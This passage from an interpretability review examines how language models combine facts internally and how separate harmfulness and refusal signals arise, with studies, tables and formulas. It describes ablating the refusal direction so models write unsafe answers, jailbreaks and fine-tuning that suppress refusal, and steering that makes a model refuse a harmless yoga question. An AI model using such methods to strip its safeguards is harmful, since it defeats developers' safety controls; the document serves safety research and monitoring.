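The evidence that the first hop was late is also fairly weak. In the failed questions, the bridge entity appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later for four of the six models and slightly earlier for the other two. In the LLaMA models, back-patching worked more often at the last token than at the bridge phrase, so the extra processing may often have helped with the second hop. Back-patching shows that many failures can be corrected using information already in the network, whether or not a late bridge entity caused them. That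 makes it a useful test for refusal too, where the late result would be the recognition of harm.

### Does the bridge have to come first?

If each hop feeds the next, the bridge entity should always become readable before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that this holds for two-hop questions but can break down for longer ones. They used Patchscopes on questions of two to four hops that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. For Llama 3 8B, the entities first became readable at these layers on average:

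| Hops | First bridge entity, at the entity named in the question | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With four hops, the final answer was readable before the first bridge entity. The order was less clear in GPT-J. At the last token, its answer to four-hop questions appeared before the bridge entities, but the first bridge entity had appeared much earlier at the entity named in the question. GPT-J's four-hop average also comes from only 42 questions.

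Liu and colleagues propose that MLP blocks in early layers recall many facts associated with the words so far, including possible final answers, and that attention in later layers then selects the answer from these. On this account, networks don't work through the hops strictly in order, and a hop-by-hop chain is just the most probable route through the process. Failures occur when the early layers recall too little or the later ones don't select the right item.

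The early readings may not show what produced the answer. Patchscopes output from early layers is noisy, and the earliest readable layer depends heavily on occasional early hits. The four-hop order in Llama 3 survived filters meant to remove this noise. But when the researchers corrupted individual states and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell, early states at the last token mattered much less in Llama 3 than states at the entity named in the question. Those early states mattered more in the weaker GPT-J. In Llama 3, which had the clearest inversion, the answer therefore seems to have been available early without contributing much.

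Layer-order inversion is therefore evidence against treating the order in which entities become readable as a record of how the network computed them. It is weaker evidence against hop-by-hop computation, and the two-hop results of Biran and colleagues fit both accounts. The same caution applies to inferred intent. If a probe detects a harmful aim in an early layer, the network may have combined the pieces of the request, or some of the words may be associated with harm.

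### Known facts that do not combine

The right order isn't always enough. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the two-hop question about where the person's spouse was born. The researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243.

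The models recalled the individual facts and usually combined them correctly when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues then trained layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second, so that the knowledge for the first hop would come earlier in the network. Accuracy stayed close to chance. If layer order had been the only problem, the model should have answered about half the questions correctly even without this intervention, because the facts would have been in the right order about half the time.

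The models did better when one of the facts was familiar. In another experiment, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B new facts, such as that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala. They then asked who created that person's favourite language, which required a fact the model had learned in its original training. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the familiar ones, and answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions. It couldn't have seen the fictional person together with the answer, so it must have combined the two facts.

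One possible explanation is that a network represents the same entity differently as an output and as an input. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce a state that leads it to output "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to look up the city from the input word "Hay". The first state may not work for the second lookup, even though it encodes the right person. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the network outputs the name and then receives it as an input word.

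Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found such a mismatch in small transformers trained from scratch. Their artificial world had 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts linking them. The models learned every fact on its own, but saw only 95 per cent of the facts in two-hop combinations. They learned to answer new two-hop questions if they had seen the second fact in such combinations, even if they had seen the first only on its own. When they had seen the second fact only on its own, they stayed near chance, however long they trained.

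The bridge entity formed correctly by layer 5 of 8 in these models. Zhang and colleagues tested whether later layers could use it by replacing the state with one for the same entity, taken from a different fact. As training went on, the models increasingly kept giving the right answer after the swap, so they had learned a common representation of the entity. The problem lay in the layers above. On single facts, the answer was already present by layer 5, and an almost linear map could take it from there to the output:

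final state ≈ W · (state at layer 5)

This approximation fitted two-hop questions much less well, because the upper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation. For the unpractised facts, those layers had learned only to pass on a finished answer, not to look one up from an entity the model had produced internally.

This result fits that of Balesni and colleagues. Their partly familiar questions also put the new fact first and the familiar one second, and pretraining may already have trained the network to start that second step from an internal representation. Neither study measured this directly, and fine-tuning a large model differs a lot from training an eight-layer one.

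The two studies still suggest that a bridge entity must appear early enough and in a form that later layers have learned to use. Safety training may create a similar problem. If a model learns to refuse mainly from requests that state their harm, the components behind refusal may respond to the representations those words produce but not to the ones the network produces by inference. The trivia experiments don't test this, but they show that a correct internal result can go unused in this way.

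Reusing layers can reduce the mismatch. When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, accuracy on questions with an unpractised second fact rose from near chance to 97 per cent if the first fact was practised, and to 84 per cent if it wasn't. On natural-language questions, the figures were 79 and 66 per cent. The bridge entity's state at layer 5 also became more similar to the state its written name produces at layer 1. The similarity rose from about zero to 0.81, where 1 means the two states point in the same direction.

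But looping the layers isn't always enough. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested questions whose bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training example. Standard and looped transformers answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then built three versions of a looped model that passed the bridge entity to the second loop as a word's starting vector. Two of them answered nearly all the questions when trained to predict only the answers. But when the models were trained to predict every token, as real language models are, accuracy rose and then fell. The models still recalled both facts but got worse at the second hop.

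This work also affects how to interpret a failed back-patch. Copying a late state into an early layer helps only if the early layer can use it, so when the patch doesn't restore the right answer, the late state may still have contained the necessary information in a form that layer couldn't use.

### How often models combine facts from memory

Success rates on ordinary trivia can be misleading, because many of the answers are open to shortcuts. A model asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "United States" only because that country often appears near her name. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to rule this out. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting entity and answer never appeared together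 in any of them. They also excluded questions that a model could answer without knowing the starting entity. This left 7,232 questions, which they used to measure

latent composability = two-hop questions answered correctly / questions for which the model knew both facts

after removing the cases where a model might have guessed or had written out the intermediate answer.

Without written reasoning, GPT-4o scored 7.6 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.4 per cent. GPT-4o scored 92.8 per cent when it could reason in writing, so it had the necessary facts and could combine them when the bridge entity appeared in the text. Average latent composability was about three times as high on a similar set of questions without the precautions.

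These scores are low mostly because about 96 per cent of the questions had a year as the bridge entity. GPT-4o scored 5.7 per cent on those questions and 84.5 per cent when the bridge was a country. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.7 and 82.6. In a smaller model, Mistral 7B, bridge countries were also readable in the activations more often than bridge years. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about countries may appear together, or already combined, more often in training data. A model's ability to combine facts evidently depends on the facts, so its accuracy on trivia may not predict how often it infers a harmful aim.

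Newer models do better. By January 2026, the strongest could answer many two-hop questions when they had to give the answer immediately. The questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, were chosen to make guessing and memorisation difficult.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

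All the models scored at or near chance with four hops. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn off reasoning, so its score excludes answers with visible reasoning. There is still a small chance that hidden reasoning contributed to its score.

Filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question, also raised the scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 per cent on two hops and 18 per cent on three, and Opus 4 scored 17 and 5 per cent. The filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the network more positions at which to process the question. It adds no layers, so the longest chain of steps before the answer stays the same. The improvement suggests that some failures come from too little parallel processing, as well as from too little depth.

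*ImplicitHop* (2026) gives more recent figures for models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with reasoning switched off. On questions built from facts the models knew, they correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of those with two hops and at most 12 per cent of those with four or more. These questions differ from the earlier ones, so the two sets of scores don't form a trend. Both sets show that current models can often manage two hops from memory but rarely four.

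### Facts given in the prompt

The pieces of a disguised request are usually in the prompt. Recalling a fact from the weights depends on the layers that hold it, but facts in the prompt are already in the residual stream at earlier positions, where attention can fetch them. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could combine some invented facts when they appeared together in the prompt, even mixed in with ten unrelated pairs, but failed to combine facts of the same kind after learning them separately in training. They suggest that prompt facts are easier to combine because the network doesn't have to retrieve them from its MLP blocks.

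For example, in the prompt "Ben was born in 1950. Ana was born in the same year as Ben. Ana was born in", an attention head can copy the year from the first sentence to "Ben" in the second. A head in a later layer can then copy it from the second sentence to the end of the prompt. If the first two sentences are swapped, the year comes after the sentence about Ana, so the network must connect Ana to the year either at "1950" or at the end of the prompt.

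*ImplicitHop* compared two sources of facts, the prompt and the models' memory. In one test, the prompt gave the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains of facts using the same relations. The models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered at least 94 per cent of questions with up to three hops. With six hops, Kimi's accuracy fell to 29 per cent and the others' fell to chance. When the facts appeared under their real names, so the models could also use what they remembered, accuracy with six hops was between 36 and 71 per cent.

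Recent models can combine two or three facts from a prompt almost perfectly, at least when the question specifies every relation between them. The same models did far worse on artificial graphs, which are networks of connected points. They could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but correctly named a point two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Twelve other models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern, possibly because a question about a graph doesn't specify a separate relation for each step, so its wording doesn't guide the search from one point to the next.

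This ability also doesn't come automatically with general training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly trained models, with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, on birth-year prompts much like the one about Ben and Ana. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them, and then asked when one of the second group was born. The models could report a directly stated year almost without error, but on this two-hop question most stayed near the one-third accuracy expected from guessing among the three years. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 per cent, and their advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

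Long filler could therefore prevent a small or lightly trained model from combining facts. Such failures may explain some of the unsafe answers that Fu and colleagues observed with long texts. But their models were much more capable, and several had recovered harmless aims from equally long texts by the time they finished answering.

Models' accuracy on facts stated in the prompt probably overstates how well they infer intent. In the library example, the prompt says that the booking is for the day after Sunday's concert, but the model has to supply the fact that Monday follows Sunday. Similarly, a disguised harmful request often contains the pieces but leaves the model to work out what they could do together from knowledge stored in its weights. Such a request requires both using facts from the prompt, which models do well, and using facts from their weights, which they do much less reliably.

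The trivia questions also specify what the model has to work out. To answer "the capital of the state containing Dallas" properly, the network has to find the state. A user who asks for help with several separate details hasn't asked what they are for, so the model may be able to answer without inferring the aim. High accuracy on two-hop questions shows that a network can combine facts when the task requires it, but the network may not combine them when the task can be done without it.

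### Concepts that nobody asked for

Networks sometimes infer things the task doesn't require. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports several cases from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using the Jacobian lens, the Anthropic researchers found that the model had detected a bug in code it was only reading and identified suspicious search results as a prompt injection, an attempt to plant instructions in material the model reads.

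The paper describes a part of the network's state that it calls the J-space. Every token in the vocabulary has a Jacobian lens vector v, a direction that makes the model more likely to say that token now or later. The J-space consists of the states that a few of these vectors can produce together:

state in the J-space = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c at least zero and k small

Most of the model's features lie outside this space, and the space has its special role only in the middle layers. In the final layers, the words the model is about to write replace the space's concepts.

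The researchers compare the J-space to a workspace because many parts of the network appear to write to it and read from it. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently, understand its input and draw many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. A bridge entity or an aim that takes several steps to infer may therefore pass through the J-space, while an aim that the model can recognise by simple association may not need to.

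Their method also provides another way to swap a bridge entity. Suppose a state contains 4 units along the vector for "Texas" and 1 along the vector for "California", plus other information. The experimenter exchanges the two amounts:

4 v(Texas) + 1 v(California) + rest → 1 v(Texas) + 4 v(California) + rest

The rest of the state stays as it was.

Training a model as a chat assistant makes its J-space represent reactions such as empathy or safety concerns more often while the model is still reading the user's message. The paper's introduction doesn't distinguish concerns about stated harm from concerns about harm the model had to infer.

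If the basic Jacobian lens shows no sign of the harmful aim, that doesn't establish that the model failed to combine the facts. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, such as "Texas". An aim assembled from several details may have no one-word name, so the model could represent it in full without the lens showing it.

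## Harmfulness and refusal as separate internal signals

After a model infers the aim of a request from its parts, it still has to represent that aim as harmful and use that representation to produce a refusal. Researchers have studied these later steps mostly with explicitly harmful requests, because models refuse those reliably. They studied refusal first, and many assumed that the internal signal behind it also represented harm.

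### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used the difference of means to find a refusal direction. They took 128 harmful instructions from four collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Chat software adds a few template tokens after each user message to mark where it ends and the reply begins. The researchers recorded the model's states at these tokens because they come after the whole instruction and just before the answer. They computed one difference of means, harmful minus harmless, for each layer and template token, which would give 160 candidates for a model with 32 layers and five template tokens. They then tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that was best at stopping refusals when removed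 and causing them when added, without changing the model's other behaviour much. Because they chose the direction for its effect on refusal, it may not be the candidate that best separates harmful instructions from harmless ones.

They then tested the chosen direction on new instructions. The 13 models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but when the researchers removed the direction in every layer and at every position, the models refused far fewer and wrote unsafe answers. When the researchers added the direction in the layer it came from, the models began refusing harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide the information because yoga might be dangerous.

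The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, so the result doesn't depend on one developer's training method. But the models usually refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the direction could represent either harm or refusal. The yoga answer is consistent with both, because adding the direction may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may have started a refusal that the model then gave a reason for.

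### More than one refusal direction

Models also decline requests for reasons that have little to do with harm, such as when a request is incomplete. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They computed each direction from at least 32 prompts that called for declining and an equal number of ordinary prompts. They then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors.

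| Kind of refusal | Cosine with a general safety direction |
|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0.73 |
| Hate speech | 0.70 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 0.63 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 0.23 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 |

Adding any of the eleven directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often a model refused. The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. With strong steering, Gemma 2 9B refused at least 98 per cent of the harmful prompts and at least 88 per cent of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers added. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The one for incomplete requests led to terse expressions of confusion, while the one for requests that treat the model as human led to reminders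 that it isn't human.

To find out why the effects were so similar, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each state as a few active features from a large dictionary. For each of eleven kinds of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished it from ordinary answers. At layer 20 of Gemma, the lists contained about 1,435 different features, and 517 appeared on every list. Most steering directions therefore probably act on a shared core of features, while more specialised features affect the wording. Different reasons for refusing may converge on this core, but the steering tests don't show how an ordinary request activates it.

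Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, identified several directions that affect refusal independently. As Wollschläger and colleagues point out, two directions can be perpendicular without being independent in this sense. Suppose that a and b are a state's components along two perpendicular directions, and a later block computes

refusal score = max(0, a + b − 5)

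If a and b are both 4, the score is 3. Removing a leaves b at 4 but reduces the score to 0, so the effect of b depends on a. If the block instead computes max(0, a − 2) + max(0, b − 2), the same state scores 4, and removing a still leaves a score of 2. Here the directions work independently, and the model might still refuse after losing one of them.

Backup paths of this kind could explain a difference between the two models that Joad and colleagues tested. Removing the direction for hate speech ended all of Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts, but Llama 3.1 8B still refused 43 per cent, down from 50. However, a small replication of the original method on the same Llama model stopped almost all refusals by removing a single direction taken from layer 12, whereas Joad and colleagues took theirs from layers 15 and 16. Subtracting each layer's own direction at every layer except 12 worked just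 as well. So refusal in this model doesn't depend on any one layer's copy of the signal, but how much refusal remains depends heavily on which direction the experimenter removes.

### Harmfulness at the last word, refusal after it

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. None of the instructions were disguised. The researchers recorded the model's internal states at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the template. Both positions have access to the whole instruction, so any difference between them must come from further processing. Zhao and colleagues had also noticed that models may stop refusing a harmful instruction when the template tokens are missing, which hints that those tokens matter for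 refusal.

At each position, they compared the state h with the average states of the two ordinary groups, harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted:

score(h) = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of accepted harmless)

A positive score means that the state is closer to the refused harmful group. The two unusual groups changed sides between the positions.

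| Instruction | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Hidden states at the last instruction token clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also covers the other template tokens and the two tokens just before the instruction's last word. In every model tested, the last instruction token was the only position where refused harmless requests and accepted harmful ones both clustered by harmfulness. A probe one or two tokens away could therefore miss this pattern.

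The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average states of harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless instructions made the models refuse them, so an ordinary steering test can't distinguish the two. The grouping doesn't fully separate them either, because the network might represent an accepted harmful request as harmful at the last instruction token and then, wrongly, as harmless a few tokens later. Both positions would then encode harmfulness.

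### The reply-inversion task

The researchers designed the reply-inversion task to rule this out by reversing the usual link between harm and refusal. They followed each instruction with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" typically opens a compliant answer and "No" is closer to a refusal, so a model that represents a request as harmful should answer with the more compliant word.

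Asked whether a request to make a cake is harmful, the model answers "No" without steering. Adding a direction that tracks harm should change the answer to "Certainly", while adding one that tracks refusal should push it towards "No". A harmful request gives the opposite test, because the model's answer starts as "Certainly". The table compares these predictions with the answers that Zhao and colleagues observed.

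| Request | Answer without steering | Change | Prediction if the direction tracks harm | Prediction if it tracks refusal | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly | No | Certainly |
| Cake | No | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No | No |

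In both cases, the harmfulness direction behaves like a harm signal and the refusal direction like a refusal signal. The last row is the most informative about the refusal direction, because there the direction changed the answer for the harmful request to "No", which it wouldn't have done by making the request seem more harmful. The cake test is weaker evidence because the answer was already "No", so a direction with no effect would also have passed.

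But a model that answers "No" here is answering the question rather than refusing, and its answer is wrong for the harmful request. The refusal direction seems to make words that usually express refusal more likely, even where they mean something else. It may be closer to a signal to start writing a refusal than to a general decision not to help.

The test has had mixed results in other models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33 per cent of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, a first attempt reversed 23 per cent. A second attempt, which compared the direction with random ones of the same length, reversed none and moved the answers towards "safe". The comparison matters because a large enough push in any direction can change a one-word answer. The causal evidence for a separate harm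 signal is therefore good in some models but not yet in all.

### When the two signals disagree

So when the harm is stated, a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. In the library example, the state at the user's last word would mark the booking as falling on a closed day, while the state at the end of the template would resemble the state for a booking the assistant accepts. This can't be a composition or labelling failure, because the network has both the aim and the label. Models also sometimes refuse requests that they represent as harmless.

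The harm signal also seems harder to change than the refusal signal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harm signal stayed largely the same. Some jailbreaks also lower the refusal signal much more than the harm signal. This makes the harm signal useful for monitoring. On Qwen2, a classifier that only checked whether a prompt's internal state was closer to those of harmful or harmless prompts identified 75 per cent of harmful prompts that used persuasion. Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect harmful prompts, identified 17.8 per cent.

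The model may also accept some harmful requests because their harm signal is present but too weak to trigger refusal. Suppose harmless requests average 0 along the harmfulness direction, refused harmful ones average 4, and refusal requires at least 3. A request at 2.5 is closer to the harmful average, so the grouping test counts it as recognised, but the model complies even though refusal does use the harm signal. A probe that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" would not show that the signal was too weak.

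Models often comply in less widely used languages with requests that they refuse in English. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied this gap in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, using harmful prompts paired with similar harmless ones. In the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions for five Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the English direction, so the model represented harm in nearly the same way in all six languages. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap in refusals isn't a failure to detect harm. However, a weaker harm signal could account for part of it, because the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts was 37.4 units in English and only 22 to 25 in the other languages, and probes were about seven percentage points more accurate in English. Wang et al. (2025),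 in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that refusal directions also transfer between languages, which makes a difference in strength more plausible than a separate mechanism for each language.

### How the signals change with depth

A request's harmfulness can generally be read from the model's internal state by the middle of the network, before the model has settled on a response. In Sarvam-30B, which has 19 layers, refused and answered requests were furthest apart along the harmfulness direction at layer 9, but they differed by only 0.95 standard deviations there, so the two groups overlapped a good deal. The difference in state between refusing and complying was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. The length of this difference grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer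 18. Some of this growth may reflect scale, because the states in the last layer are unusually long.

Kompella and Mahajan also tested how late in the forward pass adding a harm signal can still affect refusal. They took harmful requests that the model would normally have answered and added the harmfulness direction at one layer for every token it wrote. The share of requests it then refused depended on the layer.

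| Layer where the direction was added | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

We would expect this pattern if refusal depends on harm information available before about layer 12. If so, an inferred aim that the network marked as harmful only at layer 14 would have much less influence, causing a timing failure. But an artificially added vector may not act like a harm signal that forms late by itself, so the table gives only a rough idea of the limit.

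When the researchers added the direction once, at layer 10 in a single forward pass, the logit lens showed a higher score for refusal words at that layer, but the gain had disappeared by the last layer. In the main experiment, they repeated the addition at each new token, and the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests and 4 per cent of the harmless ones. With a random direction of the same length, it refused about 13 per cent of the harmful requests. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before answering, and its refusals seem to build up over that text. But in the models that Zhao and colleagues studied, the refusal signal was already readable at the template, before the model had written anything.

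*SafeDepth* adds evidence that later layers matter even when a probe can already detect harm. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on the state at the last input token. At layer 16, the probe's AUROC on new prompts was 0.946. The layer 20 probe classified 62 of 200 harmful prompts as harmful, but the model still gave harmful answers to them.

The researchers could study the later layers one by one because they used FlexiDepth, a version of Llama 3 8B that skips some of layers 17 to 32 to save computation. It gave harmful answers to 50 per cent of a set of test prompts. When the researchers made it always run layer 18 or layer 20 while reading the prompt, the rate fell to 21.9 per cent. Layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9 per cent, and layer 32 had no effect. Running layer 18 only while the model wrote its answer didn't help. So in this model, some of the computation that leads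 to refusal happens just after the layer where harm was readable, while the model is still processing the request.

Running or skipping a single later layer could also reverse the outcome for individual prompts. In six cases, skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and in one case, running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals survived such a change, so the other layers are usually enough to sustain a refusal. All these results come from a network trained to work without some of its layers, and it may be more fragile than the original.

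In another test, the researchers copied the layer-16 state from the end of a harmful request into a similar harmless request. The model began as if to refuse, then went on with the harmless task. Copying a random state of the same length didn't produce this opening. The copied state evidently encouraged refusal without replacing the model's information about the task, though a single example can't show how general this is.

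### How separate the two directions are

The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on where each is measured. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using the last instruction token for harmfulness and the template for refusal. The cosine was highest around layer 12 and low from about layer 20 to layer 28. The small replication also found its most effective direction for removing refusals at layer 12, possibly because ablating that direction removes much of the harm signal along with the refusal signal. If so, the strong effect wouldn't show that the ablation had removed only the refusal signal.

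Reblitz-Richardson found a similar dependence on position in GPT-OSS-20B. The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was 0.977 when both came from the instruction's last token, but the two sets of examples overlapped so much that the directions could hardly have differed. In the model's written reasoning, the cosine was 0.49. It was 0.16 when the harmfulness direction came from the instruction and the refusal direction from a later point, though this value may be lower partly because the directions came from different positions.

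Chua and colleagues controlled for position by extracting the harmfulness and refusal directions a second time, from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. In layer 27, the two harmfulness directions were similar, as were the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular. In layer 12, all four directions lay close to a single line. Token position alone therefore does not explain the separation in layer 27. The researchers found the same structure in five model families. They also found that a harm signal could appear while a model was writing harmful content, even when there had been none at the end of the prompt.

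A probe in the middle layers may therefore pick up both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal, and an intervention there may change both. The two are easier to separate cleanly in the late layers, but by then the model may already have computed much of the refusal signal from the harmfulness signal.

### How training builds the signals

A language model learns about harmful things during pretraining, when it is trained to predict ordinary text, and learns to refuse later, during the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues from Anthropic found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku forms a general "harmful requests" feature during fine-tuning by combining features for specific kinds of harm that it learned in pretraining.

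A simple version of such a feature would be

g = max(0, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_k f_k − c)

where each f is the activity of a specific feature, each w is a weight and c is a threshold. In the library, the specific features might respond to Mondays, public holidays and staff training days, and g would signal that the reading room is closed. With a weight of 1 on "Monday" and a threshold of 2, a booking that names the day and activates the feature at 5 gives g = 3. If the assistant has to work out the day and activates the same feature at only 1.5, g is 0. The network has inferred Monday, but the general signal stays off, which is a labelling failure.

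Other evidence points to a harm signal with several components. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of harm than refusal directions do. The exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* examines OLMo, an open model with released versions from different stages of training. The directions for different harms shared a structured region of the state space but didn't converge on a single line. One direction averaged across harms may therefore fit common harms better than rare ones.

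Refusal seems to develop later than knowledge of harm. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction in the finished OLMo-3 model with the direction that separated the same prompts before fine-tuning. Their cosine was 0.155, about twice what chance would produce, and it hardly changed over the last part of pretraining. Directions for moral content, by contrast, had settled almost completely by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which models already refused some requests before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning doesn't create refusal from nothing. But in OLMo-3 the final refusal direction has little in common with the earlier one, and fine-tuning had to connect it to knowledge of harm that the model already had.

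### Directions drawn from stated harm

Almost all of these directions come from requests that state their harm. Chua and colleagues used AdvBench, as Arditi and colleagues did. They compared 300 of its requests with 300 messages from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. The two groups differ in vocabulary, style and topic as well as harmfulness, and a difference of means captures every average difference between them. Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench relies heavily on overtly negative words, so a direction based on it may partly respond to those words. The Sarvam-30B study controls for such differences better because it pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one.

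*harmfulness directions in olmo 1* warns that a high AUROC on prompts like those used to find a direction is often misleading, because the direction may pick up superficial cues in the wording. The 0.946 in SafeDepth could be misleading for the same reason, unless the probe also works on harmful requests without such cues. None of these measurements shows whether the directions respond to harm that a model has to infer.

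Refusal also seems to depend on different internal signals in different models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the internal state between matched requests and measured how much of a full swap's effect each part produced. In OLMo-3, swapping a set of 16 directions for moral content produced 24 per cent of the effect on refusal and 66 per cent of the effect on the model's moral judgements. Swapping the harmfulness direction alone produced 33 per cent of the effect on refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping moral content produced 85 per cent of the effect on refusal and 79 per cent of the effect on judgement. When the harm lay in the user's intent, OLMo-3 refused about 17 per cent of the most serious requests, while Llama refused nine out of ten. The samples are small and the models differ in many other ways, but the contrast is what one would expect if OLMo-3's refusals depend on a narrow harm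 cue that such requests don't trigger.

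## How the harm signal reaches the refusal decision

Routing is the computation that turns a property the network has detected into a refusal or some other response. Attention heads do part of this work, because they bring information from the request to the position where the answer begins. Leaving out the rest of the layer, one head adds this to the stream at position t:

output(t) = weight(t, 1) M h₁ + weight(t, 2) M h₂ + … + weight(t, t) M h_t

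Each h is the state at one position as it enters the head's layer. M is a fixed matrix that combines the head's value and output projections. So a harm signal influences the head only if an earlier layer has produced it, the head attends to the position that holds it, and M responds to its direction.

In the library example, suppose a head in layer 17 helps to decline bookings, and its M picks out the state's component along the "closed" direction. The head gives a weight of 0.8 to the last word of the request and 0.05 to the word "after". If the closed signal has a strength of 5 at the last word, the head passes on 4. If the same signal forms only at "after", the head passes on 0.25. If the signal forms at the last word but not until layer 20, or forms in time but along a direction that M does not pick out, the head passes on nothing. A signal that forms at the wrong word or in a later layer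 than the head causes a timing failure, and a signal along the wrong direction causes a routing failure. A probe could detect the signal in all of these cases.

### Equal detection, different answers

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested whether detecting a topic determines how a model responds. If it did, models that detect the topic equally well would answer alike. The test used questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. For each model, Frank trained probes to separate sensitive questions on five subjects from matched ordinary questions, then tested the probes on a sixth subject. Human reviewers classified 32 answers in Chinese from each model, and one answer could fall into several categories.

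| Model | Probe accuracy on a new subject | Propaganda | Accurate | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 94% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 78% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 0% | 88% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 9% | 34% | 59% | 0% |

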